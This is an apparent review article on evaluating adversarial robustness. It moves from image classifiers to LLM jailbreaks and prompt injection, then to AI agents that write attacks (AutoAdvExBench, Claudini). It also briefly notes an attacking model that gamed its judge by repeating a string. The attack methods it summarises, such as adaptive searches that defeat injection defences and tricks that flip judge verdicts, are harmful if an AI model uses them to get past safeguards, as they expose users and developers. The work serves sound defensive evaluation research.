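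The index gives the new ensembles some advantage because their attacks, unlike AutoAttack's, come from the pool that defines the frontier. AutoAttack also tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines, which adds some error.

Robust accuracy at the standard budget avoids both problems. In ℓ2, the largest ensemble lowered accuracy on the 13 new models by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and by 4.8 points more on one ImageNet model. In ℓ∞, the most common test in the field, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points, so the new ensembles confirm its results there.

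An index near 100% also gives no information about attacks outside the pool. All the attacks in this pool use gradients, so the frontier could be far too high for a defence that masks gradients.

### How rankings change with the budget and the norm

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) for ranking defences. They take the largest distance that any model reaches on each image and call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A model's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. For models A and B, the frontier distances are 3, 9, 10, 14 and 20, which average 11.2. A scores 8/11.2, or 0.71, and B scores 9.8/11.2, or 0.88. B ranks first even though its robust accuracy at 8/255 is half of A's.

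The scores depend on which models are in the pool. Adding a very robust third model would raise the frontier and lower the scores of A and B by the same factor, so their order would stay the same. That order depends only on the average distances and the attacks used to measure them.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten perturbation budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

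In their published figures for CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, replacing AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensemble moves no model by more than two places in the ranking. Keeping the ensemble but ranking by the whole curve moves one model from 14th place to third and another from 15th to seventh. The second model has 58.9% robust accuracy at the standard budget, 11 percentage points below a model it overtakes at larger budgets.

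The effect is much smaller for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, where ranking by the whole curve instead of at 8/255 moves no robust model by more than two places. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of ℓ∞ curves, on ImageNet, that cross beyond the standard budget. Other pairs may cross too, since the CIFAR-10 model with the highest DOI ranked third at 8/255.

Changing the norm reorders the models even more. The table gives the DOI ranks of five CIFAR-10 models out of 20, each identified by its first designer's surname.

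| Model | Norms used in training | Rank in ℓ0 | Rank in ℓ1 | Rank in ℓ2 | Rank in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

For these models, the ranking therefore depends more on the budget and norm than on which of two strong attacks is used. This would not hold for a weak attack, or for a defence like "Ensemble everything everywhere", where changing the attack lowered accuracy by about 50 points.

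Curves can also save computation. If a new model's curve under the 4,000-query ensemble is already below an older model's curve under the 12,000-query one, there is no need to test the new model with more queries, because they can only lower its curve further. Scionis and colleagues conclude that the new model is less robust at every budget. Strictly, this holds only for that ensemble, since a stronger attack might lower the older model's curve further.

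### Tests with many types of attack

The ℓp norms leave out many changes that people would barely notice, such as slight shifts of pixels or altered colours. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types used the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The others shifted pixels (two types), changed colours, altered the image's JPEG encoding (two types), or limited the change with LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference.

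Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai's group compares each model with a specialist. The specialist is a small network, ResNet-18, that they trained against the one attack in question. The competitiveness ratio is

CR = 100 × (model's accuracy under the attack) / (specialist's accuracy under the attack).

Suppose the specialists reach 80% accuracy under one attack and 40% under another. A model with accuracies of 60% and 10% reaches 75% and 25% of the specialists' accuracy, so its average ratio is 50% and its worst is 25%. A second model, with accuracies of 40% and 28%, has ratios of 50% and 70%, so its average is 60% and its worst is 50%. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 35% against 34%, but the second is closer to the specialists both on average and in the worst case.

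The best average ratio among the 16 models was 67.76, from a model trained on three norms with extra data. Dai and colleagues see this as progress in average robustness. The best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, every model was at most 3.3% accurate under at least one attack. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be 10% accurate under any attack, because no attack could change its answer.

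Attacks that shift pixels were the hardest to resist. For elastic attacks, which are one such type, the best model's ratio averaged 38.48 over the 20 strengths. Adding a million synthetic training images improved the average over all attacks but made little difference to the worst case. Larger networks generally did no better than smaller ones.

The worst-case result is hard to interpret without knowing whether people could still recognise the images. The strongest ℓ∞ attack had a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), more than three times RobustBench's, and the strongest ℓ2 attack had five times RobustBench's. The paper prints sample images at each strength, but samples don't measure how often people would still choose the original label. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy doesn't fully solve this, because a specialist may keep giving the original label to an image that now looks like something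 else.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a different attack, which alters images with geometric masks, on people as well as models. Six people sorted the altered images into ten classes with no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level, while many models became much less accurate even at the easy level. This is a small study of one attack, but it shows that an attack outside the ℓp norms can fool models while leaving the images recognisable to people.

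### When the attack changes the true label

An evaluation normally assumes that an altered image keeps its original label. This must fail at some budget, since a large enough change can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this limit separately for each image:

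ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which people would give x + Δ a different label.

If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a model that counts as robust on x must misclassify at least one perturbed input, because it has to keep the original label for every allowed change, even one that turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

The researchers searched for such changes on MNIST by taking a digit, finding the most similar image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moving the original towards it. They also made examples by hand. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the standard one for MNIST, 21% of automatic attempts and 26% of handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

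They then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation size of 0.4. Its labels matched people's on only 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were still valid, because they prove only that the model's answer stays the same, and on these images it should have changed.

Under an ℓp norm, a harmless change to an image can be larger than one that changes its class, so no single budget separates the two. A budget small enough to exclude the changes that alter the class also excludes harmless ones that the model ought to withstand. A better measure of distance could separate them, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the closest labelled example.

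Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255 and showed them to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 of the images invalid, about 7% of the 10,000-image test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. The rest were mostly too unclear to identify.

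Assuming people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers use their scaling laws to predict that robust accuracy will level off near this figure, at about 90%, however much computation goes into training. They conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible and that attacks need to account for whether an image still fits its label.

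The attack caused only some of the human errors. People were about 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. Those errors would account for about 3 of the 9.5 points between their estimated accuracy and 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people from one research team are too few for a precise estimate.

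Invalid images explain only a minority of the model's failures. Without them, its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, so a gap of about 17 points remains. The study may also have missed some label changes, because it assumed that people would agree with the model on the 7,371 attacked images the model got right. Some of those images might have looked like another class, as the altered digits did.

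The list of invalid images can't be reused for other models, because AutoAttack changes the images differently for each model. Scores based on the whole curve need particular care because they include budgets well above 8/255. In the invented example, more than two thirds of model B's total distance comes from two images that withstand changes of 14/255 and 20/255. If people would no longer give the changed images their original labels, B earns much of its score by keeping labels that no longer apply. Stopping the curve at a budget where people still agree on the labels would prevent this.

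### How closely robust models match people

Later work gives some support to the concern about 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a reply to the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", reports that successful CIFAR-100 attacks within this budget "not infrequently" changed what people saw, which is too vague to compare with the 7% on CIFAR-10. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people often missed small alterations but usually noticed those at 8/255. This finding bears on whether an attack is hidden, not on whether the label is still right, because people can notice an alteration and still see the same object.

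Other results count against the idea that the best models now fail mainly where people would. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, such images can vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. A set of images that varies in so many directions is likely to include one close to any given picture, which would explain why a small change is enough to move a picture into the set.

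Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, but even the most robust networks confidently assigned vast numbers of images to classes that people would not choose. Most of these images are far from any test photograph, so the finding doesn't show how many errors within 8/255 are invalid.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. The four models involved matched the participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched a participant's choices at least 85% of the time.

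The figures near 50% are partly a result of the experiment's design. The two models in each pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each participant, and the average over the four models had to be about 50%. The experiment could have found one model that was consistently closer to people than the others, but it did not. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure robustness and agreement with people separately.

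## Testing the defences of language models

Researchers test language models mainly against two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, email or other material the model reads during a user's task, so that the model does something the user did not ask for.

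Neither kind of attack has an agreed perturbation budget, for reasons that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. For images, ε is meant to stop the attacker from changing the right answer. A jailbreak aims at text that the model should never write, whatever the input, so there is no natural reason to limit changes to the input. Evaluators usually let the attacker write anything, and they must report the effort allowed, such as the number of attempts, alongside the result.

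Text is also discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel by 1/255 but can't move a word slightly towards another word, so gradients are a poor guide. One standard gradient attack makes 256,000 queries, 512 in each of 500 steps, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), yet people often find better attacks by hand.

An attack's success is also harder to recognise. A person or another model has to judge whether a jailbreak produced a harmful answer, although a program can often check whether a prompt injection made the model take a forbidden action, such as sending an email. The attacker can also read each answer and try again, possibly over a long conversation.

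### What each kind of test holds fixed

| Test | The same for every model | Free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Static prompt set | The exact attack texts | Nothing |
| Automated search | The goals, the search method and the query limit | The attack text |
| Multi-turn attacker | The goals and the number of rounds | Each message, in response to the last answer |
| Human red team | The goals, the rules and any prizes | The methods, the effort and who takes part |

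A static set gives every model the same questions but isn't tailored to any particular defence. The other three designs can adapt to the defence, so two models no longer face the same attacks. A red team is the hardest to repeat because its members learn as they go and may not be available again.

### Static and adaptive tests of the same defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, later published at USENIX Security) re-tested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

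The defences were of four types. Some add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate detector to filter text, and some rely on a secret check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The attacks all repeat the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

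- Gradient search, which they used on only one defence because it is unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its scores. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case.
- A public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

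The table gives some of the evolutionary search results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The static attack is a fixed template supplied with AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs.

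| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack fails even without a defence, so a static test can't show whether any defence helps. On Gemini, the static attack already shows that Spotlighting does almost nothing. A designer who had tested on both models would have had reason to doubt Spotlighting without running a search.

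Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting make a model no more robust than it was without them. That fits the results for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger search budget to close such gaps, which is plausible because results varied a lot between runs and each case had only one run. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

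With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and in 95% when it had a full description.

People did better than the search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, and at least one participant succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination while the search ran once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

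The competition also shows that the verdict on a defence can depend on what is counted. Only 0.4% of submissions against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. That rate makes the defence look excellent, but MELON failed if a single successful attack counts as a break.

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested do not include an important type, "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides what actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen cases. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore an attack, but they provide little evidence about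 defences that restrict what the agent can do.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar result with smaller models in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight prompt-injection defences on 100 cases, using agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than 50% of cases. One defence, a trained detector, caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

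Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool, so nobody had to judge a text to score the results. Attacks without optimisation succeeded 56% of the time against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent. Comparing these rates with those for optimised attacks on defended agents can't show whether a defence makes an agent more vulnerable, because optimisation would probably also have raised the success rate against undefended agents.

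### One attempt and many

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML 2026, tests how additional rounds affect an attacker's success rate. In 21 scenarios, an attacking model tries to defeat a defending model and can see the defender's earlier answers. The defender treats every message as a new conversation. The success rate was 0–1% for the attacker's first message alone and, depending on the defender, 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds.

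The increase arises both because the attacker learns from the answers and because it gets more attempts. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 messages would succeed 14% of the time without any learning. Extra attempts alone could therefore explain much of the increase if the first-message success rate were 1%, but not if it were close to zero. A control attacker that sends 15 messages without seeing the answers would separate the two effects.

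Extra rounds don't always matter so much. *ADVERSA* (2026), a small test with three judges, found that attackers broke the model's safeguards in 4 of 15 conversations, and three of those four successes came in the first round.

Averages over scenarios also hide large differences. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Results also depended on the choice of attacker, and three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one did alone.

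Jailbreak evaluations commonly count a request as broken if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the share of requests counted as broken rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90. The same arithmetic applies to repeated draws from a randomised image defence. The share of broken requests rises much less if most of the successful attempts involve the same few requests.

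Comparing one method's best-of-k success rate with another's single-attempt rate can make an ordinary method look impressive. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for a method that varies how randomly the model chooses its words, against 31% for a rival. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) point out that the 89% came from the best of 392 answers per request and the 31% from a single answer. In their own experiments, the single-answer success rate stayed at about 20% under most settings. More random settings raised the best-of-49 rate, mainly by giving more requests a small chance of success.

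Researchers sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. This succeeded on 83% of requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best of them on the same model, though it used a different judge. A new jailbreak therefore has to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts before its success is much evidence that the method itself helps.

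The number of attempts allowed can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that rewords the request with one that puts it inside a fictional story. On Vicuna-7B, rewording had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 attempts, compared with 32% for the story with one attempt. When both had at most five attempts, the success rates were 16% for rewording and 66% for the story. The second test also reduced rewording's starting points from five to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

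### How the judge changes the result

A judge makes two kinds of error. It can miss a harmful answer, and it can flag a harmless one. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the success rate that an evaluator should expect to measure:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

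Suppose a defended model gives a harmful answer to 20 of 1,000 requests, so the true rate α is 2%. The judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 67/1,000, or 6.7%. Almost three quarters of the reported attack successes are false. If the true rate was 20% before the defence was added, the same judge would have measured 22%. The defence would have cut the true rate tenfold, but the measured rate would have fallen only about threefold. Even a perfect defence would appear to fail on 5% of requests.

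More attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's errors are independent, ten attempts at a request have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The errors on one request are probably related, so the true chance would be lower, but it would still grow with the number of attempts.

Judges can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge misses more successful attacks on one system and wrongly flags more failed attacks on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

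In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on the same 596 answers, each labelled by three people. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is another name for TPR. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
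| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted to judge | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to judge | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted to judge | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The prompted judges were small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models with tuned instructions should do better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judging methods and ran five of them on the same larger model. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On 400 labelled answers, it agreed with people 92.3% of the time and flagged 5.8% of harmless answers. JADES and those 400 answers come from the same work, which may have helped its score, but JADES also came first on a second set of 330 answers.

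A judge can get the overall rate nearly right while being wrong about many answers. On Mu's second set, people counted 73 of the 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, or 22%. The published scores for the JailbreakBench judge imply that it flagged 85, or 26%. It wrongly flagged 30 answers and missed 18 successful jailbreaks. These errors nearly cancelled out, but they might not for another model or attack.

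In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four models and found that four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did little better than chance. By contrast, Mu and Gao both found that the same classifier agreed with people about 90% of the time.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of answers. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, then tested the four judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless ones. That removes the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The near-chance result therefore applies to difficult cases and not to all answers. But flagged answers are the ones that make up a reported success rate, and by the paper's counts people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. (The percentages printed beside these counts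 are the wrong way round.)

This check lowered the measured success rate of Best-of-N more than that of any other attack. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, which gives it many chances to find an answer that the judge wrongly marks as a success. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards.

Schwinn and colleagues and Gao both correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. In the worked example it is 82% before the defence and 27% after, so applying the earlier figure to the defended model would give 5.5% instead of 2%. Solving the formula above for α avoids this:

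α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the defended model, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. The correction works only if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates for that model and attack, which requires people to label a sample of the model's answers.

Some judges measure something other than harm. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small models with a check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a model following a written rubric. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the success rates were 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%, respectively. When they read 50 answers that the classifier's scorer had picked for Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest, since the fictional-story attack scored 0% with the classifier but 37.3% with the rubric.

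The same group also sent Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each. The model had refused all 50 on a single attempt. Over 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Repetition does seem to get harmful answers from this model, but perhaps for fewer than half of the requests.

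An attacker can also fool a judge directly. Gao put a polite refusal in front of answers that the prompted judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged, and between 39% and 88% of the verdicts flipped. An automated search can find such weaknesses by accident if its goal is a high score from a judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model learned to get high scores just by repeating a string many times. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

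A badly chosen set of requests weakens an evaluation, even with a perfect judge of whether the model complied. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities that a published benchmark treated as forbidden, and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

### Have the problems become harder?

Rando and colleagues argue that work on language models is repeating the difficulties of image robustness, with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The problems are harder to define because nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" and no ε limits the size of an attacker's changes. They are harder to solve because defenders can't train against the worst case if no search reliably finds it. They are harder to evaluate because judges make errors and companies change their models without announcing it, so others can't repeat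 a test. Since a decade of work has not solved even the ℓp problem, Rando and colleagues doubt that another decade on these harder problems will bring meaningful progress.

Rando and colleagues also consider the reply that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, because some outputs are wrong in every context and the model only has to avoid them. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but point out that most models still fail against a determined attacker.

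The argument that there is little hope of principled defences is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. Evaluators can often define a successful injection exactly, as Zhan and colleagues did, and plan-then-execute defences can rule out some injections by design, which at least partly answers the argument. Measuring how much effort an attack takes can also show progress that doesn't appear in the success rate, although making an attack harder achieves much less than preventing it.

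For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend smaller problems with formal definitions. For example, an evaluator could allow the attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length. This limit would be as artificial as ε, but it would let researchers compare attacks and defences on the same terms.

### What static tests are good for

A static test needs only one query per prompt, and anyone with the prompts can repeat it. Because the attacks stay the same, a change in the score must come from the model, its randomness or the judge. This makes static tests useful for catching regressions, where an attack that failed against the previous version of a model succeeds against the new one. Each regression gives the developer a concrete failure to fix. Running the same prompts regularly can also reveal that a company has changed a model without saying so.

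An adaptive test is less suited to this job because the attacker may find different attacks each time. However, attacks found in adaptive tests can be reused in static ones. Jain and colleagues released the attacks from their benchmark in a form that others can replay against new models.

Static scores are misleading as a measure of how robust a defence is. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the static attack succeeded against the original model in 35% of cases and against MetaSecAlign in 5%, which looks like a sevenfold improvement. The adaptive search succeeded in 100% and 96% of cases, respectively. The training did make the model harder to attack, since the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37, but an ordinary attacker can easily send 37 queries.

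## AI agents as automated attackers

An adaptive attack requires someone to study the defence first, and Tramèr and colleagues said in 2020 that nobody could automate this work. AI agents may change that. An agent here is a language model that can read files, write and run programs, and choose its next step from the results. PGD already automates the search for a harmful change to an image, and the agent does the work that comes before that search. Given a defence's code, and often the paper describing it, the agent has to write an attack that works against that defence.

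### AutoAdvExBench

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents attack image-classifier defences. The benchmark has 75 defences, of which 51 are research code and 24 are simplified exercises.

To find the research code, they started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence. The researchers then hand-picked 211 that certainly proposed one, had public code and differed from one another. They kept only a few variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the rest. The code for most of the 211 papers would not run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 46 papers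 with 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version.

The exercises come from a self-study course that Google published in 2020. They also implement published defences, but in code written to be as short and easy to analyse as possible.

For each defence, the agent can use the paper, the source code, a working function that runs the defended model, and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images within an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST, with no limit on attempts or computing time. A program then measures the defence's accuracy on the returned images, so scoring needs no judge. A defence counts as broken if this accuracy is less than half its accuracy on the original images. Carlini and colleagues prefer to publish the accuracy for every defence, because a single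 count of broken defences hides partial successes.

### Results from 2025 models

The March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on several models. The version presented at ICML in July 2025 added Claude Opus 4 and an ensemble of agents.

| Agent | Version | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March | 75% | 13% |
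| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | ICML | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble | ICML | 87% | 37% |

The March text gives six as the number of research defences Sonnet 3.5 broke, which is closer to 12%, while a figure caption gives nine. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Sonnet 3.7 did worse than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but better on research code. A test made only of exercises would therefore have ranked the agents wrongly on breaking research defences, which matters more.

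Pooling probably explains part of the ensemble's lead over single agents. In the March results, at least one agent broke 20 of the 24 exercises (83%) and 14 of the 51 research defences (27%).

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap between results on exercises and on research code to real code being messier. That is probably the main reason, but the two sets may also differ in how many defences can be broken at all. The research set includes adversarially trained models such as TRADES, whose accuracy was 85.4% on the original images and 57.2% under the best agent's attack. It would count as broken only if its accuracy fell below 42.7%, which even a perfect attack might not achieve. The leading RobustBench model keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would not count as broken by this rule either. A perfect attacker might therefore score well below 100% on the research set.

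All of these scores come from models available by mid-2025, and no later scores on this benchmark seem to have been published, so the existing ones are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### Where the agents failed

Given only the code and the paper, none of the three models tested could write a successful attack, even in eight attempts. Letting them run their code and correct it up to 30 times produced successful attacks on three defences. Carlini and colleagues did much better by splitting the job into four steps, which also made it possible to see where each attempt on the research code stopped:

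| Step | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to class probabilities | 15 of 51 | 31 of 51 |
| Make that function differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Attack with a single gradient step | 8 | 13 |
| Attack with many steps, as PGD does | 6 | 11 |

Sonnet 3.7 failed on 40 defences, and on 20 of them it never got past the first step, which comes before any attack. Many defences process the image with ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into the form an attack needs. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but rejected it because the outputs did not match exactly.

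Another nine attempts failed at the second step, almost always because the defence contained an operation with no obvious derivative, which is the problem BPDA addresses. In the remaining 11, the agent obtained a gradient but could not use it well enough. In one case, the agent had written its own gradient for a non-differentiable operation, and this gradient just returned the sum of the input pixels. The result was nonzero but contained no information about how to fool the model. When masking made the gradient misleading, the agent never found the right fix.

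The age of the software mattered too. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Sonnet 3.7's 11 successes were therefore all among the other 35 defences, a success rate of 31%. The 16 failures provide no evidence about how robust those defences are.

*Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* indexes the agents' logs by defence and model, so readers can check why a particular attempt failed.

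### Agents that write new attack algorithms

By 2026, researchers were also using agents to invent attacks that work on many models. Automated attack design predates this use of agents. *ARMOR++* (2026), which uses an agent to combine known attacks on deepfake detectors, cites two earlier systems that used evolutionary search to discover attack algorithms.

In *Claudini* (2026), an agent developed white-box attacks against language models. Such an attack searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output. The agent started with the code and scores of more than 30 published methods. In each round, it wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next one. *Claudini* then tested the methods on cases the agent had not seen.

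One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that decides whether a request is safe to pass on. Two independent runs of 100 rounds produced methods that succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. The published methods fit the single training request more closely but worked less well on new ones.

In another experiment, an agent developed its attack methods on three small models, using random strings as the target outputs. Its best method succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests against MetaSecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such attacks. The best published method succeeded in 82%, even after a program had tuned its settings.

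*Claudini* describes this process as an automated form of adaptive attack. That description fits the first experiment, where the agent worked on the target itself, but fits the second less well, because nobody had adapted the winning method to MetaSecAlign. The second result shows the agent had found a stronger general attack, which would be a good candidate for a fixed ensemble.

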